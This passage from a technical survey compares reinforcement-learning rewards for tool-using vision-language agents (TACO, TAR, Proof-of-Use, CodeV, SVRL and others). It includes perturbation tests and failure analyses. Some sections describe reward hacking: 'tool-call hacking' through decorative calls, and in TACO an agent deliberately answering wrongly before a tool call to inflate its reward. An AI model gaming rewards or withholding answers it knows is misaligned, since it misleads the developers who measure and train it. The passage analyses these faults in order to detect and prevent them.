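| Wrong tool | 17.9% | 14.5% | 18.2% |
| Wrong goal | 4.5% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| Evidence returned but unused | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The duplicate penalty nearly eliminated redundant calls. Choosing the wrong tool is now the most common fault by far.

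These figures depend on the judge. In a blind audit of 100 of its decisions, human labels matched 97. This is encouraging, but the sample mixed labels for calls with grades for answers, and the paper doesn't report agreement on each separately, so it gives no miss rate or false-credit rate for calls. The audit also didn't cover the two decisions that make up the training reward.

Long and colleagues also ran NTEP-8B with and without tools on 2,317 questions. Tools raised its accuracy from 51.8% to 68.8%, changing 21.9% of answers from wrong to right and 5.0% from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit was on the search benchmarks. On HR-Bench 4K, the agent was right 79.4% of the time without tools and 81.2% with them, yet it averaged 1.10 calls per question. Its training may explain this, because only five of the 4,855 training questions had a list with no necessary calls, which gave the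 agent almost no practice at recognising when it could answer directly.

In the last test, the researchers took an agent trained only on search and gave it a zoom tool that it hadn't used during reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the three visual benchmarks rose from 75.0% to 82.3%, and its calls fell from 1.68 to 1.29 per question. The agent evidently learned when to use the new tool. But the original Qwen3-VL-8B scores 81.4% on these benchmarks with no tools at all, so most of the improvement only recovered accuracy that the agent had lost when it had only search tools. The researchers didn't repeat the test with an agent trained on outcome rewards, which might have adapted just as well.

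### TACO: answering before and after the tools

Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *TACO*, do without a list of evidence. Their agent, which they presented in June 2026, writes Python code to crop or rotate images and do calculations. During training, the model has to give an answer just before it runs any code. It answers again after it has received the last result and reasoned about it. A program scores each answer as +1 if it is right, −1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is missing. The value of using the tools is

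Δ = score after − score before

This includes a no-tool run in every attempt. The answers with and without the tool follow from the same initial reasoning, so comparing them is less noisy than comparing two separate runs.

Δ also determines which parts of the attempt receive credit or blame for the final answer:

| Before | After | Type of call | Text that receives the answer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
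| Wrong | Right | Useful | The whole attempt |
| Right | Wrong | Misleading | The code and the reasoning after it |
| Right | Right | Redundant | The reasoning before the code |
| Wrong | Wrong | Failed | The reasoning before the code |

With this routing, a redundant call gets no credit for a right answer, and correct early reasoning isn't penalized when a tool result later leads to a wrong one. The paper's pseudocode differs from its main formula, which matters to anyone reimplementing the routing. In the pseudocode, the reasoning after the code always receives the answer's advantage, even if the call was redundant or failed.

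GRPO also turns Δ into a second advantage, with a weight of 0.15. It applies to the whole attempt unless the call was misleading.

Suppose three of four attempts make a redundant call and answer correctly, while in the fourth a call turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Ordinary GRPO would give the redundant calls an advantage of +0.5. TACO gives them no share of the answer's advantage, but their Δ of 0 is above the group's average of −0.5, so they still get a small advantage of +0.075 after weighting. A redundant call gets a negative advantage only if the group's average Δ is above zero, for example because a tool call corrected the answer in another attempt.

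Similarly, Feng and colleagues don't penalize failed calls for a wrong answer, because they don't want to discourage the agent from trying tools on hard questions. But the rule doesn't distinguish reasonable attempts from pointless ones, so it treats an agent that redisplays the original image and then answers wrongly the same as one that crops the right region and misreads it.

When an agent makes several calls, TACO credits them only as a group. The café agent can't name the café without tools, so its first answer would be wrong and its second right, and all five calls, including the repeated reading, would count as useful. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and note that almost all their attempts contained a single call.

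Rewarding the difference between the two scores prevents one kind of cheating. When the researchers rewarded the sum instead, the model could earn more by writing its conclusion early, because both answers would then copy it. Average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 72.0% to 67.5%. But an agent can still raise Δ by giving a wrong answer before the call, even if it already knows the right one. The low weight on Δ limits this incentive, but the paper doesn't test for it. A developer could compare the answers before the call with answers from an ordinary no-tool run. If the answers before the call became less accurate during training, the agent might be withholding answers it knows.

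On 12 benchmarks, the 7B agent averaged 68.1%, compared with 63.7% for PyVision-RL, the next best of the code-writing and visual agents compared. The 7B agent was also faster than the five agents timed against it, taking 2.3 seconds per question on V\*, compared with 2.8 for the next fastest. Switching off the routing lowered its average on five benchmarks by 2.0 points.

The evidence that TACO reduces unnecessary calls is less direct. Feng and colleagues infer the reduction from shorter answering times and from responses that became about 11% shorter during training, but don't report the number of calls. They also show ordinary GRPO only in training plots, not in the benchmark results, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy gain came from the new reward.

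### TAR: how much the answer depends on the search

TACO registers a change only if an answer switches between right and wrong. *TAR* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, November 2026) uses a finer measure for agents that can search the web or search by image. It starts with an attempt in which the agent used search and answered correctly. It then calculates the probability that the model would write that same final response given the full record of reasoning, calls and results, and the probability given only the original image and question.

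v = mean log-probability per token with the record − the same mean without it

D = 1 − e^(−v), limited to the range 0 to 1

D is the proportion by which the typical probability of a token falls when the record is missing. If the typical probability drops from 90% to 30%, D is about 0.67. The reward for a correct attempt that used search is then

R = 1 − max(0, 0.15 − D)

A search reduces the reward only if D is below 0.15, and by at most 0.15. Wrong answers and direct answers get no penalty. In one example, the agent searched for information about an object it could already recognise as a totem pole. D was 0.117, so the reward fell to 0.967. In another, the agent needed news of a 2025 plane crash. D was 0.66, so the agent kept the full reward.

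Xu and colleagues trained two models with this reward and compared it with three others. The first is an ordinary outcome reward. The other two penalise search directly. One takes 10% off the reward for any correct answer that used search, and the other takes off 15% for each query.

| Training | 9B: accuracy | 9B: questions with a search | 35B: accuracy | 35B: questions with a search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
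| Supervised only | 48.68% | 64.14% | 52.67% | 67.00% |
| Outcome reward | 53.28% | 98.70% | 55.22% | 95.54% |
| TAR | 53.23% | 78.97% | 55.62% | 75.92% |
| Fixed discount | 49.88% | 44.97% | 53.68% | 45.30% |
| Charge per query | 48.70% | 40.13% | 50.24% | 23.51% |

The model trained with TAR matched the accuracy of the one trained with the outcome reward while searching on about 20% fewer questions. It still searched more often than the supervised model, so TAR limited the increase in searching from reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

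The total number of calls fell by less, about 14%. On questions where the agent searched, the average rose from about 1.66 to 1.78 calls. We would expect this from the formula, because it removes the whole record at once. In the café example, the answer would be improbable without the record, so an attempt with nine calls would keep the same full reward as one with three.

The researchers tested whether TAR was choosing which searches to skip or whether any policy that searched less would have done as well. They randomly mixed answers from the outcome-reward agent and the fixed-discount agent in proportions that matched TAR's search rate. TAR was 1.0 points more accurate than this mixture with the larger model and 1.2 points more accurate with the smaller one, so it chooses which searches to skip better than chance.

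TAR's advantage over direct penalties comes mainly from the searches its agent keeps. On the questions where the outcome-reward agent searched and TAR's agent did not, the two agents' accuracy differed by at most half a point. The agents trained with direct penalties also skipped nearly all of these searches and did about as well on these questions, but they lost accuracy elsewhere by skipping searches they needed.

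Making the direct penalties smaller didn't solve this problem. Even a penalty of 1% per query or a 5% discount kept the 9B model's search rate below 50%, and its accuracy stayed at least 2.7 points below what it reached with the outcome reward. These results from real training runs are evidence for the effect described in "Penalising the number of calls", where GRPO's division cancels out the size of a small penalty.

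D is only a rough guide to whether a search was needed. Xu and colleagues took correct attempts by the supervised models, removed the search record and sampled 16 new answers for each. Among attempts with D below 0.15, accuracy fell by 55 points for the larger model and 60 for the smaller one. TAR would have penalised these searches even though many mattered. These results come from small samples of 5 and 11 attempts.

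One possible reason is that D averages over the whole final response, which can include concluding reasoning. Suppose only one token in a 40-token response depends on the search. If that token's probability falls from 90% to 1% without the record, D is 0.11 and the search gets a penalty. In a 20-token response, the same change gives a D of 0.20 and no penalty. A developer could reduce this effect by scoring only the words inside the answer tags, although Xu and colleagues didn't test that.

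Comparing the two probabilities may also matter less than TAR's design suggests. A version that used only the probability computed without the record, rescaled to between 0 and 1, reached 53.16% accuracy and a search rate of 77.83% with the 9B model, almost the same as TAR. The main signal seems to be whether the answer was already plausible from the image and question. TAR's advantage is that it doesn't need rescaling for each dataset.

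### Credit for new evidence and for guiding the next call

The answer may improve only after several calls combined. *EG-GRPO* (Luo, Gao et al., 2026) addresses this for text-only search agents. Each training question comes with a list of the facts needed to answer it. A judge model finds the first turn that supports each fact, and that turn gets credit for it. Later turns that support the same fact get no credit for it, but earlier turns receive part of the credit, reduced by 5% for each turn in between.

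If the café's name and founding year were the two facts, each would be worth 0.5. The totals for the five calls would be:

| Call | New credit | Total including later discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Crop the sign | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2. Read the name | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 3. Read the name again | 0 | 0.475 |
| 4. Search for the founding year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5. Subtract the years | 0 | 0 |

The crop gets credit even though it isn't on the list. The repeated reading gets almost as much credit as the search, only because it came first. Where possible, EG-GRPO then compares calls that the agent made when it knew the same facts. The agent knew only the name when it made calls 3 and 4, so they are compared with each other, and the repeated reading ranks slightly below the search.

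EG-GRPO raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by 5.0 points over ordinary GRPO for a 4B model and by 3.6 points for a 30B model. EG-GRPO isn't designed to reduce tool calls. The number of calls fell during training, but more slowly than with ordinary GRPO. Luo and colleagues see the slower decline as a benefit because the agent was less likely to stop searching too soon.

A different approach is to measure whether one call leads to a better next call. Cheng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment*, do this with MedPACT, an agent that zooms in on medical images to answer multiple-choice questions. It can earn credit for a crop in two ways:

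- **Immediate credit:** the correct option becomes more probable than it was before the crop, and more probable than it would be after a random crop of the same size.
- **Credit for guidance:** the model proposes next actions after seeing the real crop and after seeing a random one. The training program carries out both sets of actions from the same point, with the real crop in the record. The crop earns credit if the actions it prompted make the correct option more probable.

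MedPACT uses the larger of the two and adds it only to the tokens that requested the crop. It counts guidance only if continuing with the crop also works better than answering immediately or continuing without it.

Both parts raised the 8B model's average accuracy on four benchmarks, from 56.7% with an outcome reward alone to 59.5% with immediate credit added and 62.5% with both. Cheng and colleagues also compared crediting only the tool-call tokens with spreading the same total over all the tokens in an attempt. Crediting only the tool-call tokens reduced the 8B agent's calls per question from 0.57 to 0.43 on familiar benchmarks and from 0.68 to 0.51 on new ones, with slightly higher accuracy. This suggests that NTEP-R could gain from attaching its scores to individual calls instead of adding them together.

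### What each design needs and what it misses

All five designs need a reference answer for each training question. Their other requirements differ:

| Design | Other preparation | Judge model | Extra work during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTEP-R | List of necessary evidence | For calls and open-ended answers | Judging each call against the list |
| TACO | Answers that a program can check | None | Two short answers per attempt |
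| TAR | None | For answers | Two probability calculations per correct attempt that used search |
| EG-GRPO | List of necessary facts | For evidence and answers | Finding the first source of each fact |
| MedPACT | Answer options | None | Up to 24 trial actions and 29 answer scores per call |

TACO adds the least computation to a training run. TAR's calculations took 100 to 160 seconds per training step in Xu and colleagues' setup. Stopping them halfway saved a little over an hour but lowered accuracy by 0.7 points and raised the search rate slightly. None of the five designs adds computation after training.

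The lists are a bigger obstacle. They are easiest to get when a program generates questions from known facts, as in EG-GRPO. For other questions, a teacher model has to work out what was necessary, and it may leave out a good alternative. If the founding year were printed on the café's menu, an agent that read it there instead of searching the web might lose points under NTEP-R, because the list names web search as the tool.

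The next table shows how the designs would treat three calls that are hard to judge. The entries follow from the formulas and are not experimental results.

| Design | Repeated reading of the sign | Crop that pays off two calls later | Search that confirms a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTEP-R | Penalty | Penalty, unless it is on the list | Credit |
| TACO | Credit, along with the other calls | Credit, along with the other calls | No credit for the answer |
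| TAR | No penalty | No penalty | Penalty if the answer was already probable |
| EG-GRPO | Slightly less credit than the search | Credit | Credit |
| MedPACT | None, or negative | None | Credit if the answer becomes more probable |

MedPACT evaluates each call by looking only one action past it. In the café example, the crop and the reading that follows it don't establish the café's age, so the crop earns no credit. TACO and TAR avoid this problem by evaluating the whole record, but this also prevents them from singling out the repeated reading.

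The last column partly depends on what the developer wants. Suppose the model thinks the café opened in 1987 but is only 60% sure. TACO treats this as a correct answer and the search as redundant, although such a guess would be wrong four times in ten. MedPACT would give the search credit for the increase in confidence. NTEP-R and EG-GRPO would give it full credit even if the model had been 99% sure, because the founding year is on the list. They can therefore train an agent to look up things it already knows.

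None of the five papers compares its method with any of the others or with the citation-efficiency reward. *EG-GRPO* comes closest, comparing its method with the citation-based reward that Zhang and colleagues developed for text-only search agents. Crediting the turn that first found each fact gave higher average accuracy than the citation-based reward, by 3.7 points for the 4B model and 1.8 for the 30B model. Both methods start from a list of necessary facts, so the gain probably comes from crediting individual turns.

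TACO can't separate one call from another, but this hardly matters for an agent that usually makes one call per question. It also takes little compute, so it is a sensible first choice for such an agent. TAR suits search agents whose main fault is searching when they already know the answer. If the waste comes from repeated or misdirected calls in long attempts, the reward has to assess the steps within each attempt. Of these designs, NTEP-R has the best evidence of reducing such calls.

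## Checking whether tool results are used, ignored or trusted too much

A tool call is decoration when the agent's answer doesn't depend on the result, even if the agent cites it. For example, a web search may return the café's founding year but not affect the answer, because the model already knew the year or ignored the result. The opposite fault is overreliance, as when the search returns the wrong year and the agent repeats it despite having better evidence. Correcting one fault can worsen the other, since an agent trained to follow its tools more closely will also repeat more of their errors.

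TRACER's removal test and NTEP-R's check that the agent extracted the necessary information both address decorative tool calls, whose results the agent doesn't use. Neither tests how the agent reacts to a false result.

### Tool-call hacking and Proof-of-Use

*PoU* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "tool-call hacking" for calls that raise an agent's reward even though the agent doesn't really use the results, and for relying on one tool for everything. One example is DeepResearcher+, a search agent trained with a larger set of tools but rewarded only for its answer and format. It made 94.6% of its calls to web search and rarely opened the pages it found.

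Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, is a text-based system. Its tools search the web, read web pages, search a document collection and look up facts in a knowledge graph, and none of them handles images. After each tool result, the agent has to declare whether the result was helpful and which of the returned passages it is relying on. Ma and colleagues first posted the method in October 2025 and later revised it. In the revised version, the reward is the average of three parts:

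- **Citation:** a declaration earns +1 if it is well formed and names real passages, and −1 otherwise. "Helpful" has to come with at least one passage and "not helpful" with none.
- **Sensitivity to evidence:** the agent's verdict should change when the evidence changes.
- **Answer:** this part combines how well the cited passages support the answer with whether the answer is correct. Correctness counts for more as the agent improves.

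The second part is a perturbation test, which alters a result to see how the model responds. Suppose the model gives a 90% probability to the verdict "helpful". The training program replaces the cited passages with unrelated text and recalculates the probability. If it drops to 20%, the agent gets a reward of 0.7, and if it stays at 90%, the agent gets no reward. If the verdict was "not helpful", the program instead replaces one of the results with an invented passage that looks relevant, and the reward increases with the rise in the probability of "helpful". The program tests only one step per attempt to save computation.

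This test measures only the agent's verdict on each passage, so an agent could judge every passage carefully and still answer from memory. The invented passages are relevant but not necessarily true, so the reward trains the agent to recognise relevance but not to spot falsehoods. This training might even make the agent easier to mislead, but Ma and colleagues don't test that.

Like TRACER, Proof-of-Use gives an agent a higher reward for searching for something it already knows than for answering directly. A correct answer without tools earns nothing for citation, sensitivity or support, so its total reward is at most 1/3. A correct, well-supported answer with valid citations earns at least 2/3, even if the verdict doesn't change when the evidence is altered.

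The resulting agent was more accurate than DeepResearcher+ on all seven question sets, by 7.2 percentage points on average. Both had the same tools, but Proof-of-Use was first trained on demonstrations written by GPT-5, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference. After training on the demonstrations alone, the agent scored 45.5% on HotpotQA, compared with 67.2% after reinforcement learning.

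In a cruder test, Ma and colleagues also replaced the text of a result with the single word "content". DeepResearcher, the original agent with fewer tools, wrote that it had found the information and carried on. The Proof-of-Use agent said the result was unhelpful and tried another tool. Ma and colleagues describe this contrast as consistent but don't report how often it occurred.

### Whether crops show the object in question

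A simple first check for image tools is whether a crop contains what the question asks about. *CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o the question and each crop, and asked whether any relevant object was clearly visible. An attempt passed if at least one crop did. On the V\* benchmark, only 57% of DeepEyes's correct answers passed, as did 43% of those from Pixel-Reasoner, another cropping agent.

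The table gives percentages of all questions. "Shown" means that the answer was correct and at least one crop showed a relevant object.

| Agent | V\*: correct | V\*: correct and shown | HRBench-8K: correct | HRBench-8K: correct and shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 84.8% | 49.7% | 69.1% | 6.7% |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 79.6% | 34.1% | 68.5% | 7.6% |
| Thyme | 82.7% | 7.0% | 71.2% | 1.2% |
| CodeV | 84.8% | 68.0% | 71.3% | 13.3% |

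DeepEyes and CodeV were equally accurate on V\*, but CodeV's crops were much more often relevant. Thyme's figures are low mostly because it rarely called a tool. On the very large images of HRBench-8K, the judge seldom rated even CodeV's crops as relevant. The crops may have missed the object, or the object may still have been too small for the judge to detect.

Much of CodeV's lead on V\* comes from its training reward. In addition to rewarding correct answers, CodeV uses a judge model to rate whether each tool output provides useful evidence. The judge is given the question and the output but not the agent's code or reasoning, so the agent can't get a higher rating by describing a bad crop persuasively. On tasks that don't need a visual search, the agent gets almost no reward for tool use and is penalized for misuse, such as repeated crops that change nothing. But on search tasks the reward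 averages the ratings, so a second good crop of the same object doesn't lower the reward.

A relevant crop still might not affect the answer. Hou and colleagues tested this on V\* by altering every image the tools returned. They masked them, replaced them with noise, swapped in crops from elsewhere in the original picture or removed them. The table shows how often the agent's behaviour changed, as a range across the four alterations.

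| Agent | Reasoning changed | Next tool action changed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel-Reasoner | 17–40% | 3–18% | 1–4% |
| DeepEyes | 3–6% | 0–0.5% | 5–6% |
| CodeV | 79–90% | 24–51% | 8–10% |

DeepEyes nearly always continued without reacting, which is strong evidence of decoration. CodeV usually reacted, often by trying another crop, yet its answer stayed the same at least 90% of the time. Hou and colleagues found that it often switched to a different route, such as answering directly. CodeV evidently reads its crops but seldom needs them on V\*, where its base model scores 75.0% without tools. Recording only the final answer would have hidden most of the difference between the two agents.

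The small differences in the last column are less reliable. On V\*, 5% is about ten answers and 10% about nineteen. Some answers would also change if the agent were rerun with the original images, and Hou and colleagues don't report how many.

### Rewarding the right image region

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCite-RL*, reward an agent for citing the correct part of a document page. The agent finds the page, crops it in stages, and gives its answer together with a box around the evidence. Each training question comes with the correct box. The reward includes scores for finding the page early and answering correctly, and two for location:

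coverage = area of the correct box inside the last crop / area of the correct box

overlap = area shared by the cited box and the correct box / total area the two boxes cover

The coverage score discourages the agent from cropping out the evidence along the way, and the overlap score encourages it to cite a precise region at the end. If the café's sign fills 2% of the photograph, for example, a "crop" of the whole photograph has a coverage of 1 because it loses no evidence, but citing the whole photograph gives an overlap of only 0.02.

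The following results are for the 7B model on Wiki-VISA, a set of questions about Wikipedia pages:

| Reward | Answer accuracy | Average citation overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 60.00% | 36.05% |
| Without coverage | 57.60% | 34.50% |
| Without overlap | 54.00% | 13.15% |
| Without either | 54.20% | 20.56% |
| Without the answer reward | 53.20% | 41.65% |

Rewarding coverage alone gave worse citations than rewarding neither score, because the agent learned to make very large crops. Rewarding both scores improved the citations and the answers. The agent in the last row, trained without an answer reward, had the best citations but the worst answers, so good citations don't guarantee good answers.

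Zhao and colleagues also had a judge decide whether the cited region was sufficient, directly supported the answer and contained nothing redundant. On Wiki-VISA, MCite-RL, which was trained with citation rewards, passed in 44.8% of cases, compared with 22.8% for VRAG-RL, a similar agent trained without them.

The method requires correct bounding boxes for training, which are expensive to produce for ordinary photographs. It also gives no reward unless the agent retrieves, crops and cites, so it can't teach the agent to answer directly. Checking whether the agent used the evidence it cited still requires a perturbation test.

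### Learning to reject irrelevant results

*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues) examined how an earlier agent, MMSearch-R1, handled 2,000 questions about images. Nearly 45% of the results the agent retrieved were irrelevant. Even when it wrote a suitable query and retrieved relevant evidence, it answered wrongly in over 28% of cases. It also searched unnecessarily in over 30% of cases and failed to search when it needed to in over 10%.

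Their method, SVRL, trains the agent to rate each result as useful (1) or not (0) before it continues. During training, GPT-5 sees the same results together with the correct answer and writes its own ratings. The reward for a correct answer is then multiplied by four factors:

- **Search:** 0.1 if the agent searched on a question that the base model had answered correctly without tools, and 1 otherwise.
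- **Number of queries:** the share of the requested search queries that are valid and different from each other.
- **Quality of queries:** how well the proposed queries agree with GPT-5's view of which are useful.
- **Ratings:** how well the agent's ratings of the results agree with GPT-5's.

A wrong answer earns only a small reward for format. Even a correct answer can lose much of its reward through the multiplication. In one example, three of the four requested queries counted and one of the three ratings agreed with GPT-5's, so a correct answer would keep only a quarter of its reward (3/4 × 1/3). As with OTC, a single lucky guess without tools can discourage a search that the agent needs. After training, the agent no longer needs GPT-5.

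Across five benchmarks, SVRL averaged 61.3% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for an improved version of MMSearch-R1, and searched on 55.6% of questions instead of 69.4%. The search factor doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop in searches, because an intermediate version with the search factor but without the trained ratings still searched on 80.3% of questions in the FVQA test set, the same as the baseline. Adding the ratings lowered the search rate on that test set to 61.3% and raised accuracy from 59.9% to 64.2%.

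It is less clear whether the agent became better at using the evidence it found. Among wrong answers, the share with relevant evidence in the search results rose from 30.1% to 37.0%. But there were fewer wrong answers overall, so these failures stayed at about 13% of all questions. With SVRL, the agent may have found relevant evidence more often and so had more chances to misuse it. Still, at least part of the gain seems to come from better searches rather than better filtering.

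While developing SVRL, Sathish and colleagues rewarded good queries without the search factor, and the agent searched on nearly every question to collect the reward. A reward for handling results well can therefore lead to more calls, even if it applies only to correct answers.

### Learning which tool to trust

Filtering out irrelevant results doesn't help when two relevant results contradict each other. Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, studied this problem with TEA-CXA, an agent that answers multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Its tools are two medical models, MedGemma and Lingshu. In one example, Lingshu gave a detailed but wrong answer and MedGemma gave a short, correct one. An untrained agent followed Lingshu, probably because its answer was more detailed.

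TEA-CXA learns from experience which tool to trust. It is prompted to pick one at random when two tools disagree, so that different attempts at the same question try both. The reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus 0.1 for meeting each of two format requirements. GRPO then makes the agent more likely to trust the tool that tends to be right on that type of question.

| Agent or tool | Accuracy on all 618 questions | Correct choice when the tools disagreed |
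|---|---|---|
| Base model without tools | 52.4% | – |
| MedGemma alone | 66.7% | – |
| Lingshu alone | 70.2% | – |
| Untrained agent with both tools | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| TEA-CXA | 73.8% | 63.8% |

The last column covers only questions on which the tools disagreed and one was right. The published percentages correspond to 174 such questions, of which TEA-CXA got 111 right. Based on the two tools' overall scores, an agent that always used Lingshu's answer would have got about 98 right, or 56%. TEA-CXA therefore learned more than which tool is better on average, although the margin is only about 13 questions. On the largest of the three question sets, it chose correctly 56.3% of the time, barely better than the best untrained method (55.5%).

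The base model was much less accurate than either tool, so depending on the tools was reasonable here. The problem to correct was that the agent chose between them based on how they were written. This training can't help when both tools make the same mistake, and it doesn't reduce calls, because the agent has to call both tools to find out whether they disagree.

### Whether agents still examine the image

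An agent with search and code tools may also neglect evidence in the image. *ReVision* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-397B-A17B on 11,572 visual questions with and without tools. Tools raised overall accuracy from 57.8% to 60.1%, but on 9.70% of questions the answer changed from right to wrong. Some of these answers would have changed between two identical runs, for the reasons given in "Comparing runs with and without tools".

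With access to tools, the model also wrote 60.5 to 89.8% less reasoning per turn, depending on the benchmark. Total reasoning per question fell on five of the six benchmarks. This is consistent with the model handing work over to its tools, but Pan and colleagues say they haven't shown that shorter reasoning causes the errors.

On one question about a map of mining areas, the model answered correctly without tools by connecting a large area marked "Ironstone mined" with longwall mining, a method of extraction. With tools, it made five searches and found that fireclay occurs with coal and that coal is often mined by longwall. This indirect link led it to the wrong answer.

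ReVision adds an action that the model can use at any point. The action calls the same model again with the original image, the question and the record so far, but without external tools. In this call, the model re-examines the image, compares it with the evidence and returns an analysis to the main run. On the mining question, the model used this action after three searches and recovered the right answer.

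No training is involved. Accuracy rose on all six benchmarks, by 1.3 to 7.5 points over ordinary tool use, and the model wrote only about 5% more reasoning. Pan and colleagues also tried simpler ways to encourage reasoning:

| Method | MSEarth-MCQ | VisualSimpleQA | WorldVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool use | 68.37% | 65.55% | 36.32% |
| Instruction to think more | 68.60% | 64.43% | 30.73% |
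| Compulsory thinking after every three steps | 68.54% | 62.49% | 34.09% |
| ReVision | 71.17% | 73.06% | 40.90% |

More reasoning alone did not produce ReVision's gains, and it lowered accuracy on two of the three benchmarks. But part of ReVision's benefit doesn't come from the second look at the image. When the action returned only a placeholder, accuracy on VisualSimpleQA still rose to 71.00%, which is most of the gain. On WorldVQA, the placeholder version reached only 37.73%, so most of the gain there depended on examining the image again. The placeholder version takes less compute, so developers who copy the method have reason to test it too.

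### Testing an agent by changing its results

Anyone who can edit what a tool returns can run a perturbation test. Here are four edits for the café question:

| Edit | Café example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank the result | The search returns no text | Whether the agent notices and needs the result |
| Insert a wrong value | The search gives 1967 instead of 1987 | Whether the answer follows the result |
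| Insert an irrelevant result | The search returns a page about another café | Whether the agent filters its results |
| Swap the image region | The crop shows the menu board instead of the sign | Whether the agent examines the crop |

The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the agent several times without tools, and sort the questions into those it usually gets right and those it usually gets wrong.
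2. Run it with tools and save the state just before one of the results arrives.
3. Confirm that the original result reached the model. In *Harness-Bench* (2026), a comparison of the software that runs agents, notices about shortening the context replaced tool results in 38 of 237 inspected runs of one setup. The model never saw those results, so it would be wrong to say that it ignored them.
4. Restart from the saved state several times with the original result. These runs show how often the answer changes by chance.
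5. Restart the same number of times with the edited result, and let the agent continue normally.
6. Record the final answer, and also whether the agent questioned the result or made another call.

Step 5 matters because later tool results can contain the same evidence as the edited one. If someone changed 1987 to 1967 in a finished trajectory, the calculator's result would still be 32, and the agent could copy it. When the agent continues from the edited search result, it has to do the subtraction again. For the same reason, an edit to the café's name has to cover both readings of the sign, and a swapped crop has to go to both the text-recognition tool and the model.

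A wrong value is the most informative edit, because it predicts a specific wrong answer. An agent that believes the café opened in 1967 should answer "52 years". The meaning of the outcome depends on what the model can do without tools:

| Outcome | Model usually right without tools | Model usually wrong without tools |
|---|---|---|
| Answer follows the wrong value | Overreliance | Normal dependence on the tool |
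| Answer stays correct | The call was probably unnecessary | The evidence came from somewhere else, such as another result |
| Agent questions the result or checks it | Healthy caution | Healthy caution, at the price of another call |
| Answer changes in some other way | Confusion or chance | Confusion or chance |

For the original café question, "52 years" is the right response to the false search result, because the model has no other source for the founding year. If the sign also read "since 1987" in large letters, the same answer would be overreliance. A single rate of changed answers would mix these two cases, so it is better to report them separately. An agent that follows false results on 90% of the questions it can't answer alone and 10% of those it can is using its tools well. If both rates are 90%, it relies on the results too much, and if both are 10%, it mostly ignores them.

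A blank result is easier to produce but less informative. If the answer stays correct, the agent didn't need the result but may still have read it, as CodeV usually did. If the answer gets worse, the result was necessary. If the agent claims to have found something in a blank result, as DeepResearcher did, the tool call was decoration regardless of the final answer.

The runs with the original result are the baseline. If the answer changes in 30% of edited runs and 10% of unedited ones, the edit accounts for about 20 percentage points. With one run of each kind on 200 questions, the 95% margin of error on that estimate is about 8 points, so a difference of a few points between two agents could easily be due to chance.

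Developers who use this test as a training reward should include both kinds of question, because rewarding the agent whenever its answer follows the edited result would train it to trust anything a tool returns.

### Sorting wrong answers by their root cause

Perturbation tests require new runs. For trajectories that already exist, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenVLHarness*, provide a useful sorting scheme. Their system connects vision-language models to tools for perception, search and code. They had a strong model, Kimi K3, read 9,893 failed runs by Qwen3-VL-8B and name the main cause of each. Its labels agreed with human labels on 92 of 100 runs. The scheme has four causes, shown here with café examples and possible remedies:

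| Root cause | Café example | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't call a tool it needed | It guesses the founding year | Clearer instructions about when to search |
| The tool's output was wrong | Text recognition misreads the name | A better tool, or a check against the image |
| The output was correct, but unusable or ignored | The search gives 1987 and the agent uses another year | A more readable result, then training |
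| The agent reasoned badly | It subtracts 1987 from 2019 and gets 42 | A calculator or a stronger model |

Wrong tool output caused 75% of failures in counting and locating objects, mostly because the tools missed or merged objects in crowded pictures. In visual search and research, the most common cause was not calling a needed tool, at 49%. Correct output that the agent ignored or couldn't use accounted for 3 to 8% of failures in every category.

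Decoration may be more common than that low figure suggests, because Zhou and colleagues examined only wrong answers. Their sample therefore excludes cases where an agent ignores a crop and still answers correctly. Their system also converts tool output into labelled pictures and short, readable descriptions. When they gave the 8B model the same tools in a rawer form, its score on general visual questions fell from 58.0% without tools to 52.4%. Clearer tool descriptions and readable output raised it to 56.1%. Far more failures might belong in the third row if tool results were poorly formatted.

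To find overreliance, a reviewer has to split the cases in the second row by whether the agent could have seen that the output was wrong, for example because the sign was legible. If it could have, it relied on the tool too much. If not, the tool is at fault. TEA-CXA's method applies when different tools make different mistakes, and ReVision's applies when the image contradicts the result.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether such a diagnosis helps choose a remedy. For each failure, Kimi K3 recommended either rewriting the instructions and tool descriptions or building a new tool from existing ones. On two benchmarks where it mostly recommended rewriting, rewriting raised accuracy by 4.1 and 3.7 points, while new tools added at most 0.2. On two others where it mostly recommended new tools, new tools raised accuracy by 8.2 and 4.5 points, while rewriting lowered it slightly.

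## Choosing how thorough the agent should be

Even after training has removed the calls that do nothing, an agent can usually gain some accuracy by making more calls. A second search may reveal an error, and a closer crop may make a letter legible. The developer has to decide how many extra calls one more correct answer is worth, which depends on what the calls cost, how much accuracy they add and how much harm a wrong answer does.

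### Why a call costs more than its own price

Suppose each tool result is 1,000 tokens long. After the first call the model reads one result, and after the second it reads two, because the first is still in the context. Over the five calls of the café trajectory, it reads 1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000 + 4,000 + 5,000 = 15,000 tokens of results. With only the three necessary calls, it would read 6,000. Dropping 40% of the calls therefore removes 60% of this reading. For n results of L tokens each, the total is

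L × n(n + 1) / 2

The model also reprocesses the instructions, the question and the photograph at every turn. It runs once more than it calls tools, so if those inputs take 3,000 tokens, they add 18,000 tokens with five calls and 12,000 with three.

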